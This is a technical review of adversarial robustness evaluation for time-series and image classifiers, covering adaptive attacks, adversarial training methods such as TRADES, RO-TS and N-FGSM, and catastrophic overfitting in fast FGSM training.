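Testing a model on the published series is what *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls a zero-knowledge attack, in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. The paper describes resisting such an attack as a bare minimum. It recommends adaptive attacks instead, which the attacker designs after studying the finished defence for ways around it. The paper was last updated in February 2019, eight months before the first version of the time-series study.

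An adaptive attack takes more work than running standard software. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes separate attacks on thirteen defences, each developed by reading the defence's paper and forming hypotheses about why it might fail. The paper adds that many of the underlying techniques may still have merit, but that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test.

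Since then, a standard set of attacks has made it much easier to run a reasonable first test. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), researchers adopted it partly in response to the checklist, because its settings are fixed and its attacks are diverse. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust image classifiers. AttackBench ranks attacks so that researchers can choose the implementations that come closest to a model's worst case. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents it as a remedy for flawed tests that can invalidate claims of robustness.

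Defences need to be tested with adaptive attacks as well as standard ones. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One did well when the attacker computed gradients through the compression, but failed when the attacker used gradients from a substitute. Another kept most of its accuracy under every attack, and PGD with the defence's true gradients was the most damaging attack or close to it, as we would expect if its robustness were real.

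Attacks on time series can also make unrealistic changes. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, tested a classifier that helps operators at the particle physics laboratory CERN align equipment in the Large Hadron Collider. The system normalises each stretch of sensor readings before classifying it. Changing the normalised values can produce a series that no real sensor readings would yield, so the researchers attacked the raw readings and computed gradients through both the normalisation and the classifier.

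The same issue affects the UCR data, since the published attacks altered series that were already normalised. A system that normalised them again would partly undo the changes. The effect is probably small, because a budget of 0.1 can shift the mean by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. Fink and colleagues also point out that gradient attacks are incomplete, so failing to find an adversarial sample doesn't prove that none exists.

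For the eight datasets of the 2019 study, a sound test could go as follows:

1. Train several ResNets per method from different random starts, including some on the original series alone, all with the same optimiser settings.
2. Attack each network with PGD on its own gradients at a budget of 0.1, from at least ten random starting points. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
3. Add an attack without gradients, and transfer samples both from undefended ResNets and from other networks trained with the same defence. A version of Square Attack for time series could alter short stretches of readings instead of square patches.
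4. Count a series as correct only if the network classifies it correctly before the attack and after every attack.
5. Repeat the test at larger budgets and check that accuracy eventually falls to zero.
6. If the classifier discretises its inputs, compute gradients through a smooth approximation, as Athalye and colleagues did.

FGSM and BIM, the two attacks in the study, would add little to this list. The checklist warns against relying on FGSM alone and treats BIM as nearly the same attack as PGD.

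The computation is feasible. The eight test sets contain 11,909 series, so running 100 steps from each of ten starting points would take about 12 million gradient computations per method. Training the eight undefended networks for 1,500 passes through their 3,655 training series took about 5.5 million.

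## Time-series classifiers trained and attacked with fresh gradients

In *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series*, Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2020) trained networks on FGSM samples and then attacked them again. They used UCR data, as Sarkar and colleagues did. The trained networks resisted both FGSM and BIM. Their resistance to BIM is better than one might expect, because image networks trained against a single-step attack like FGSM often fail against multi-step attacks like BIM.

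The result is white-box evidence only if the BIM samples came from the retrained networks' own gradients. If the samples were carried over from undefended networks, the result would have the same weakness as the 2019 test.

Either way, the finding makes Out-Sign-Grad's large gains more believable. If that method moves its samples in the direction that raises the loss, its steps have the same signs as FGSM steps on the network that supplied the gradients. The finding does not support the two slope methods in this way, because their signs do not depend on a network.

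### Strong attacks on handwriting data

One benchmark applied defences that had worked on images to time series and tested them with much stronger attacks. Its main dataset, Character Trajectories, records the position and pressure of a pen as someone writes one of 20 characters. Each series has three channels of 206 readings, and the test set has 869 series.

The benchmark compared ordinary training with PGD adversarial training and with TRADES, a method that adds a second term to the loss:

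loss on the clean series + w · (the largest divergence between p(z) and p(z′) over all z′ within the budget)

Here p(z) and p(z′) are the network's class probabilities for the original and altered series. The divergence is zero when the two are equal, and the weight w sets how strongly training penalises a difference. All the defended networks trained with a budget of 0.3, close to the largest step of 0.33 in Sarkar and colleagues' samples.

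The researchers then ran five attacks on each network, at budgets from 0.05 to 0.3. Their PGD attack took 100 steps from each of ten random starting points and kept the best result. Each step was a fiftieth of the budget, so 100 steps could cross the full allowed range. They also ran FGSM with 100 restarts, random noise, and two attacks that use only the network's outputs. They attacked the true label, whereas Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked the predicted one.

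The worst attacks reduced the ordinary network's accuracy almost to zero. Adversarial training and TRADES both made the network much more robust to attacks with and without gradients. The researchers saw consistent results on several other datasets. Clean accuracy on Character Trajectories was as follows:

| Training | Weight w | Clean accuracy | Errors in 869 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 98.16% | 16 |
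| PGD adversarial training | – | 95.40% | 40 |
| TRADES | 0.01 | 95.63% | 38 |
| TRADES | 0.1 | 97.70% | 20 |
| TRADES | 1 | 95.05% | 43 |
| TRADES | 10 | 88.61% | 99 |

Accuracy was 2.8 points lower with adversarial training, but the size of this drop is uncertain, because differences of about two points may come from chance variation between training runs. TRADES with a weight of 0.01 is almost the same as ordinary training, yet that network made 22 more errors than the ordinary one and 18 more than the network with a weight of 0.1. The loss of nearly ten points at a weight of 10 is too large to be explained by chance.

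These results are the best evidence here that loss-gradient samples can make a time-series network robust to white-box attacks. They are also relevant to output-gradient methods, because TRADES chooses its alterations by how far they change the network's outputs, without using the true label. Unlike Out-Sign-Grad, which uses a fixed set of samples and follows the derivative of one output, TRADES recomputes its samples throughout training and searches for the largest change in the whole set of probabilities. Its success shows that samples chosen using a network's outputs can improve robustness, but it doesn't show that a fixed set of them would.

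### Why a limit on each reading may suit time series poorly

All of these attacks limit how much each reading can change. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) argues that this limit is a poor measure of similarity for series with sharp peaks and fast oscillations.

| Series | Readings | Largest change at one reading | Time-warping distance |
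|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | – | – |
| Same peak, one reading later | 0, 0, 0, 3, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Small step at every reading | 0.1, −0.1, 3.1, −0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Dynamic time warping, used in the last column, matches the readings of two series in order but lets one reading match several neighbours. It uses the matching with the smallest total difference between readings. By this measure the delayed peak is identical to the original. A budget of 0.1 per reading allows the jagged version but excludes the delayed peak, even though a short delay rarely changes what a recording means.

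A per-reading limit can also be too loose. Belkhouja and Doppa found pairs of series from different classes in the Chlorine Concentration dataset that were at most 0.3 apart in Euclidean distance. An FGSM step of 0.3 at each of the 166 readings has a Euclidean length of about 3.9, so it can move a series much further than the distance between those pairs. The series won't necessarily end up in the other class, since the direction of the step also matters, but its original label may no longer be correct.

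Even the smaller budget of 0.1 may be too large for such pairs. At a Euclidean distance of 0.3, two series of 166 readings typically differ by only about 0.02 per reading. If they never differ by more than 0.2, the series halfway between them is within 0.1 of both. A classifier can give that series only one label, so it must be wrong for one of the pair, and no training method can achieve perfect attacked accuracy.

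Belkhouja and Doppa report similar findings for most of their nine datasets, which include CricketX and CricketZ. They conclude that training on adversarial samples with the original labels can teach a network the wrong classes. Some researchers still find this argument persuasive. The slides for *Security of Time Series Machine Learning*, a 2025 CySER workshop talk at Washington State University, describe most existing attacks as inefficient or inapplicable for time series. But the severity of the problem depends on the dataset. On Character Trajectories, training with a budget of 0.3 lowered clean accuracy by only a few points, so most of the altered series must still have been distinguishable.

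### Limiting a series's statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa's alternative, TSA-STAT, limits changes in summary statistics of the series. It works like this:

1. Write the altered series as a polynomial in the original, such as a₀ + a₁z + a₂z², with separate coefficients for each reading.
2. Compute one loss that falls as the network moves towards a chosen wrong class, and another that measures changes in the mean, standard deviation, root mean square, and either skewness or kurtosis.
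3. Adjust the coefficients by gradient descent to reduce the sum of the two losses.

The study trained networks on samples from TSA-STAT, FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error. FGSM and PGD had budgets below 0.4. Training on samples from the three standard attacks reduced clean accuracy, and FGSM samples reduced it most. Training on TSA-STAT samples did not reduce it and sometimes raised it. One network improved from 90% to 97% on Synthetic Control, and another from 83% to 96% on Chlorine Concentration. These figures are averages over ten runs.

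Training on FGSM samples did harm, but Out-Sign-Grad slightly raised average clean accuracy, even though the two methods may use the same signs. Step size could explain the difference, because FGSM moves every reading by the full budget, while Out-Sign-Grad may barely change flat stretches. The networks and most of the datasets also differ, so only a direct comparison could separate these explanations.

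The networks trained on standard samples remained easy to fool. On two datasets of human movement recorded by sensors, TSA-STAT produced the intended wrong class at least 70% of the time in most tests. Belkhouja and Doppa computed these attacks using only one undefended network and transferred them to the retrained networks, but the attacks' success still shows that the retrained networks are vulnerable.

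Failed transfer attacks are much less informative. On Character Trajectories, TSA-STAT samples transferred to two recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time, succeeded on less than 6% of the series. The benchmark's white-box attacks brought an undefended network's accuracy on the same data close to zero. The gap is partly because TSA-STAT aimed for a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. Still, a defender who saw only the transfer result would badly overestimate the network's robustness.

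Limits on summary statistics do not guarantee that an adversarial sample keeps the shape that defines its class. Shuffling all the readings in a series would destroy that shape but leave the mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and root mean square unchanged. TSA-STAT's polynomials may rarely produce anything so extreme, and plots of its samples show them close to the originals.

Belkhouja and Doppa also offer a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that the predicted class stays the same if a series's mean changes by less than a computed bound. As stated, the guarantee is too broad. Every series in the 2015 UCR archive has a mean of zero, so a classifier would have to give them all the same label. The theorem behind the certificate compares a classifier's most common answers under two kinds of random noise, one with zero mean and one with a shifted mean, which is a much narrower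 result than protection from an attacker who chooses each reading.

### Training with an elastic distance

Time warping addresses order directly. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, built it into adversarial training with a method called RO-TS. They replaced the fixed budget with a penalty:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, z + δ, y) − λ · D(z, z + δ) ]

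The attacker may make any change δ but pays for its distance D from the original series, at a price set by λ. For D, the method uses a smoothed relative of time warping. Where time warping keeps only the best way of matching two series, this distance combines all possible matchings:

D = −ν · log Σ exp(−d/ν)

The sum runs over the matchings, d is the total difference under each, and ν controls the smoothing. As ν approaches zero, D approaches the time-warping distance. The smoothing makes D differentiable, so its gradient can guide the alterations. Even two series of ten readings have about 1.5 million matchings, but an exact calculation can reuse work across them, so it takes time proportional to the square of the length. RO-TS reduces the computation further by sampling some of the matchings at each step and keeping a running average.

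Belkhouja and colleagues tested RO-TS on nine datasets, measuring accuracy under FGSM, PGD and random noise and averaging over ten runs. In most cases, networks trained with RO-TS were more accurate than those trained on FGSM or PGD samples. On MoteStrain, a set of sensor readings, the RO-TS networks' accuracy stayed steady while the others' fell.

It is odd that RO-TS would beat PGD training under PGD itself, since PGD training prepares a network for that attack. One explanation may be weak baselines. The researchers describe adversarial training as adding adversarial samples to the data, which could mean they generated the samples once and didn't update them during training. If so, their baselines were weaker than the benchmark's adversarial training, which worked well. The RO-TS networks may also mask gradients. The only gradient-free attack the researchers list is random noise, which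 is too weak to detect masking.

Belkhouja and colleagues also ran the RO-TS training procedure with ordinary Euclidean distance in place of the elastic distance D, a comparison that avoids the problem with the baselines. The Euclidean version did significantly worse on ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports, and about equally well on Synthetic Control and a dataset of articulated words. Elastic distance therefore seems to help on some datasets and rarely to hurt.

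This matters for In-Clamp-Grad because adding an unclamped slope approximately shifts a smooth series in time. The shift is tiny by time-warping distance but can be large at individual readings. Training on slope samples may therefore make a network more robust to disturbances that FGSM and BIM barely test. Testing this would require an attack that warps time, such as those studied in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022). More recently, *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) seeks certified robustness under time-warping distance for anomaly detection.

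### Self-supervised models on 128 datasets

In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, Kroll (2025) ran a much wider set of attacks, on three self-supervised models across all 128 datasets of the newer UCR archive. These models learn to summarise series without class labels. Kroll then trained a conventional classifier, a support vector machine, on the summaries.

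The attacks used the same budget as those of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, 0.1, but reduced accuracy far less. The table gives the average drop in percentage points.

| Attack | TS2Vec | TS-TCC | Series2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.7 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| BIM | 5.7 | 5.4 | 15.9 |
| PGD | 5.5 | 13.5 | 20.5 |
| PGD transferred from a separately trained TS-TCC | 6.1 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| One alteration for all series, found without gradients | 5.5 | 7.3 | 21.6 |

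Kroll concludes that TS2Vec is the most robust model and credits its training, which compares differently cropped and masked versions of a series at several time scales. This explanation is plausible, and it is attractive because nobody trained these models on adversarial samples. The undefended ResNet lost more than half its accuracy in the earlier attacks, so a loss of six points would be remarkably small.

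The results suggest gradient masking, at least in part. BIM did less damage than FGSM to TS-TCC. A single perturbation applied to every series did slightly more damage to Series2Vec than white-box PGD, which tailors its changes to each series. For TS2Vec and TS-TCC, PGD attacks transferred from another model did at least as much damage as PGD attacks using the model's own gradients.

The transferred attacks are especially informative because Kroll trained their source models on only 15% of each training set. For TwoLeadECG, which has 23 training series, that is three or four series. Gradients from such a model should be a poor substitute for the target's own.

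Kroll suspects masked gradients in TS-TCC but treats TS2Vec's even results as a sign of strength. The separate classifier could also explain those results. An attack on the complete system has to follow gradients through both the summary and the support vector machine, and gradients from a different loss could point in less damaging directions. The true white-box accuracy of all three models may therefore be lower than the figures in the table.

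Results on some datasets differ greatly from the averages. On Chlorine Concentration, where Belkhouja and Doppa found that the classes lie close together, PGD cut Series2Vec's accuracy from 74% to about 25% and TS2Vec's from 75% to 43%. On ItalyPowerDemand, which also resisted the original attacks, TS2Vec stayed at 95%.

The thesis includes no training on adversarial samples, so its results don't show how slope, output-gradient and loss-gradient training compare. They are another reason to test these methods with transferred attacks as well as white-box ones.

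### No repeat of the 2019 comparison

Nobody appears to have trained the same network on slope, output-gradient and loss-gradient samples and then attacked each version with its own gradients. Related work covers parts of this comparison. *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack* (2023) applies FGSM, BIM, PGD and adversarial training to seven models, but mostly for predicting numbers instead of classes. *Time series adversarial attacks* (Pialla, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) studies smooth perturbations and defences. Smooth attacks would be a natural test for In-Clamp-Grad because its alterations are also fairly smooth wherever the series is smooth.

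The closest recent work is *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025). It proposes five defences based on data augmentation and two combinations of them, and compares them with PGD adversarial training. One combination, which uses an ensemble of networks, improved both clean accuracy and robustness. On InceptionTime, a convolutional network for time series, training with this combination took 29.37% as long as PGD adversarial training.

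That saving is the best practical reason to revisit the 2019 methods, which also avoid the repeated attacks of PGD training. On present evidence, PGD training on fresh loss gradients is the safer choice for white-box robustness. A method that takes less compute would still be useful if it kept a good part of that robustness, but no one has measured whether training on slope or output-gradient samples does so.

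## Sign-gradient training on images, with and without random noise

Researchers have tested sign-gradient training much more thoroughly on images than on time series, comparing it with random noise of the same size and attacking the trained networks with strong iterative methods. Single-step training can make an image network robust to white-box attacks, but that robustness can disappear partway through training while accuracy on clean images rises.

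### FGSM and random noise on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with fresh FGSM samples, using ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. As controls, they trained one network on images with each pixel randomly shifted by +ε or −ε, and another on images with uniform noise between −ε and ε. They tested the networks on FGSM samples.

| Training | Error on FGSM samples |
|---|---|
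| Clean images only | 89.4% |
| Clean images and FGSM samples | 17.9% |
| Random signs, same step size | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise up to the same size | 90.4% |

Choosing the signs from the loss gradient lowered the error by more than 71 points, compared with three points for random signs. The random-sign control resembles Rand-Grad, which gained 12 points on time series. However, that gain was measured under a transferred attack, which retraining alone can weaken.

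FGSM training also reduced the error on clean digits. With 240 units per layer, the error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes in 10,000 test images. A larger network with 1,600 units per layer overfitted when trained only on clean images and had an error of 1.14%. With FGSM training, its error averaged 0.78% over five runs. By contrast, PGD training on colour images usually lowers clean accuracy.

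The 17.9% figure only measures resistance to FGSM, the attack also used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues did not test whether the network would resist an iterative attack, because BIM, which is iterative, appeared two years later.

### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet and found that the trained networks classified the altered images more accurately than the clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. The attack uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the alteration contains information about the label that a network can learn to use.

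Logistic regression shows clearly how a label gets into the alteration. The gradient of its loss with respect to the input is (p₁ − t)w, where w is the weight vector, p₁ is the predicted probability of class 1, and t is 1 for examples of class 1 and 0 for the others. FGSM therefore adds −ε · sign(w) to every example of class 1 and +ε · sign(w) to every other example, so a classifier that detects which pattern was added can identify the label without using the original image. Logistic regression can't exploit this because the same weights determine both the pattern and the prediction, but a deep network has enough capacity to learn the pattern separately.

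One remedy is to compute the gradient from the predicted label, as Ismail Fawaz and colleagues did in their time-series attacks. This helps only partly in training, because a network soon predicts most of its training labels correctly. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), which introduced cascade adversarial training, reports label leaking even when the true labels were not used to make the samples. It attributes the effect to single-step training. After such training, a small step along the gradient from the clean image can lower the loss instead of raising it.

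Label leaking could also have contributed to Out-Sign-Grad's gains, since its training samples and the attacked test series probably carry similar label-dependent patterns. The evidence for label leaking is weak, however, because attacked accuracy never exceeded clean accuracy.

### How a network can weaken its own training attack

Tramèr and colleagues identified a more general problem in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). FGSM training solves

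minimise over θ the average of L(θ, z + ε · sign(∇L(θ, z)), y)

and the weights θ appear in it twice. They determine the loss at the altered image, and they also determine the gradient that chose the alteration. Training can therefore succeed by lowering the loss throughout the allowed region, or by bending the loss so that the gradient leads to a harmless point. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the second kind of solution can be a global minimum of the training problem.

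The table shows invented losses for two networks at points along a single FGSM step.

| Share of the full step | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a robust network | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Loss of a network with a bent loss | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

FGSM training measures the loss only at the end of the step, so it favors the second network. PGD takes smaller steps and would stop near the middle, where the second network gives the true class a probability of only 10%.

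Real networks can have a loss of this shape. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a failed network that had trained on steps of 8/255 (8 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale). Its accuracy was high under FGSM steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, since the network resists steps of particular sizes but not smaller ones.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues also trained on samples made with other, already trained networks. The network being trained does not affect the direction in which those samples are perturbed, so it cannot make them easier by distorting its own gradient. On ImageNet, the resulting networks were more robust to samples transferred from networks that had not been used in training. This method is the closest image counterpart to Out-Sign-Grad, which also takes its signs from a fixed network.

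### Catastrophic overfitting, step by step

FGSM training often produces real robustness at first and then suddenly loses it, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked this failure in a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point within ε of it. Alignment is 1 when the gradient points the same way throughout that region and near 0 when the gradients are unrelated.

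| Measurement | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The change took a single epoch, or pass through the training set. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment and saved the weights every few dozen batches. Together, the two studies show the following sequence:

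1. Early in training, gradient alignment is high, so one FGSM step finds nearly the worst point within the budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.
2. Over 200 to 300 batches, the directions that FGSM and PGD choose drift apart. The cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 in Pan's runs, while accuracy under PGD still held.
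3. Accuracy under PGD then collapses within about 75 batches. Between two sets of weights saved 100 batches apart, it fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.
4. FGSM samples no longer challenge the network, so it is in effect training on clean images. The training loss stays low and gives it no reason to go back.

An epoch in Pan's experiment has about 383 batches, so testing once per epoch gives no warning of the collapse. Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters. Weak tests are also misleading. After the collapse, accuracy under PGD with only three steps was 86%, a clear case of gradient masking.

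The failure can also occur in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which greatly amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find individual filters that caused the failure in deep networks.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a preset answer. On this view, the network learns to respond to the FGSM pattern itself, much as it does in label leaking. This would explain why accuracy under FGSM can double during the collapse and sometimes exceed clean accuracy.

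### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed a simple fix in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They start from a random point within the budget, take one gradient step, and clip the result:

δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇L(z + η)), −ε, ε), with each ηᵢ drawn uniformly from −ε to ε

They recommended a step size of α = 1.25ε. They found this random-start FGSM comparable to PGD training, with about twice as much computation per epoch as ordinary training. They suggested that it works because its samples fill the whole allowed region, whereas samples from FGSM without the random start lie only at the corners, where every pixel has moved by exactly ε.

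Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by forcing PGD's training samples onto the corners. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so samples from the interior were not necessary. They proposed that the random start helps mainly by making the total change shorter. A pixel that starts at −ε and moves up by 1.25ε ends only 0.25ε above its original value. One that starts at +0.5ε and moves up by the same amount gets clipped at ε. For an input with n values, the expected squared length of the change is

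n(−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3)

With α = 1.25ε, the expected squared length of the change is 0.79nε², compared with nε² for FGSM. The typical length is therefore about 89% of FGSM's, which matches an FGSM step of roughly 7/255 when the budget is 8/255. Shorter changes help because the error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the length.

The decisive test was to train a network with a 7/255 FGSM step and no randomness. Its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for training with the random start and 36.4% for training with the full FGSM step. All three runs used early stopping, which saves the weights from before any collapse.

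With a random start, training still fails, but at a larger perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the largest budget that worked rose from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's solution, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the failure even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as FGSM training.

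### Noise as augmentation

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, achieved similar results without the extra computation. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the data instead of as part of the attack:

1. Add uniform noise between −k and k to each pixel, usually with k = 2ε.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the noisy image and move each pixel by ε in the direction of its sign.
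3. Train on the result without clipping it back to within ε of the original.

Clipping would remove much of the gradient step's effect. If the noise has raised a pixel by 2ε, the gradient step takes it to either ε or 3ε above its original value, and clipping then sets it to ε above in both cases, so the direction of the step makes no difference.

N-FGSM's changes are about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's, so a shorter change cannot be the only way to prevent the collapse. Whether training collapses depends on the amount of noise relative to the gradient step. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, training with a step of 1.25ε gave 0% accuracy under PGD when the noise was 0.5ε, but 49.7% when it was ε. Raising the step to 1.5ε without adding more noise caused a collapse again. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss around each image, which would keep the gradient reliable over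 a longer distance. Noise alone gave little protection except at small budgets, consistent with the MNIST controls.

The next table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD with 50 steps from each of ten random starts. De Jorge and colleagues trained and attacked each ResNet-18 with the same budget, and averaged three runs without early stopping. CIFAR-100 has small colour images in 100 classes, and SVHN has photographs of house-number digits. PGD-10 is adversarial training with ten-step PGD.

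| Dataset and ε | FGSM | Random-start FGSM | N-FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 88.8% / 67.1% | 89.7% / 66.1% | 88.4% / 67.1% | 88.3% / 68.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 6/255 | 85.6% / 56.3% | 87.0% / 54.9% | 84.7% / 56.6% | 84.8% / 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.4% / 0.0% | 84.1% / 46.1% | 80.6% / 48.1% | 80.7% / 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 82.1% / 0.0% | 85.2% / 0.0% | 76.0% / 41.6% | 76.1% / 45.0% |
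| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 64.5% / 39.7% | 65.9% / 38.4% | 64.0% / 39.5% | 63.9% / 40.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 6/255 | 63.9% / 10.9% | 62.2% / 30.8% | 59.5% / 32.1% | 59.4% / 33.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 53.4% / 0.0% | 55.3% / 0.0% | 54.9% / 26.5% | 54.8% / 28.6% |
| SVHN, 2/255 | 96.0% / 86.5% | 96.2% / 86.2% | 96.0% / 86.4% | 95.9% / 86.9% |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 95.7% / 13.6% | 95.1% / 71.3% | 94.5% / 72.5% | 94.4% / 74.8% |
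| SVHN, 6/255 | 93.7% / 0.6% | 95.1% / 0.1% | 92.3% / 58.4% | 92.5% / 63.9% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 91.7% / 0.3% | 94.5% / 0.0% | 89.6% / 45.6% | 89.7% / 54.0% |

At perturbation budgets below the point of collapse, all four methods perform similarly. N-FGSM never collapsed in these tests, and its clean accuracy was almost the same as PGD-10's. It was less accurate than PGD-10 under attack, by a margin that grew with the budget and reached eight points on SVHN at 8/255, but it needs only two gradient computations per weight update, compared with eleven for PGD-10.

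Clean accuracy does not show whether robustness has collapsed. On SVHN at 6/255, random-start FGSM had higher clean accuracy than N-FGSM or PGD-10, but almost no accuracy under attack.

### Why the failure starts at different budgets

Plain FGSM training fails at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, around 6/255 on CIFAR-100 and by 4/255 on SVHN. With a random start, it fails at 10/255, 8/255 and 6/255 respectively. The order of the datasets has no settled explanation, but it may reflect how far the gradient stays reliable. Training works as long as that distance covers the whole step, and the distance depends on the data, the network and the training run.

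The same ε can be a bigger change on one dataset than on another. One rough measure is how quickly accuracy under attack falls as ε grows, even with PGD-10 training. When ε rose from 2/255 to 12/255, this accuracy fell to 50% of its value at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, 43% on SVHN and 41% on CIFAR-100. This fits the earlier failures on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but it doesn't explain why SVHN fails before CIFAR-100.

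Teymourian and colleagues found a more extreme case in PathMNIST, a set of medical images of tissue. At a budget of 8/255, a network trained with N-FGSM had only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. They point to the dataset's fine textures, uneven class sizes and short distances between classes. When classes lie close together, the network's prediction must change over a short distance, so its loss probably has to curve more within the budget. The same reasoning could apply to SVHN, where small strokes distinguish some digits, though nobody has tested this directly.

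Whether FGSM training collapses also depends on the network. In de Jorge and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM still worked at 8/255 on a VGG-16, an older design without shortcuts, and gave 44.0% accuracy under PGD. Random-start FGSM at 8/255 worked on the ResNet-18 but collapsed on a wider residual network. Pretraining appears to help. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that FGSM training from scratch on the Caltech256 image dataset collapsed at 8/255, but that FGSM fine-tuning of a pretrained network stayed stable up to 12/255 when it changed only the bias terms or small added layers.

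Chance also affects whether a run collapses near the limit. On CIFAR-100 at 6/255, plain FGSM averaged 10.9%, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across three runs, so some runs had collapsed and others had not. On ImageNet at the same budget, de Jorge and colleagues saw plain FGSM collapse while the random-start version did not, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the reverse.

A budget that is safe on one dataset may therefore fail on another. This could explain why the time-series networks that Rathore and colleagues trained on FGSM samples still resisted BIM. Their budget may have been below the level at which FGSM training fails on those datasets.

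### The sign, the raw gradient and the steps between them

FGSM's equal steps are optimal for a linear loss with a separate limit on each pixel, but they also turn small, unreliable gradient entries into full-sized changes. Other limits lead to other steps. If the limit applies to the p-norm of the change, (|η₁|ᵖ + … + |ηₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), the best step on a linear loss is proportional to

sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1))

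At p = 2 this is the raw gradient, and as p grows it approaches the gradient's sign. The table shows several rules applied to a gradient with four invented entries, scaled so that the largest change is 1.

| Rule | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Rise in linear loss | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient (p = 2) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.001 | 1.010 | 1.01 |
| p = 5 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.32 | −0.18 | 1.060 | 1.45 |
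| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.111 | 4 |
| Sign, smaller half set to zero | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.100 | 2 |

Setting the two smallest entries to zero reduces the rise in loss by 1% but halves the squared length, which roughly halves the error of the linear approximation. The raw gradient looks efficient in this example because one entry dominates. Suppose instead that the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, has one entry of 1 and the rest are all 0.1. With the same largest change to any value, the raw gradient raises the linear loss only about a tenth as much as the sign does.

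That weakness may explain why Goodfellow and colleagues found training on scaled raw gradients a much less powerful regulariser than training on signs. They suspected that the raw-gradient samples were too easy. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) reached the opposite conclusion, with a clean error on MNIST of 0.78% for the raw gradient and 0.84% for the sign. The difference is only six images in 10,000, though, and Goodfellow and colleagues' larger network also reached 0.78% using the sign. Neither comparison shows which method makes a network more robust.

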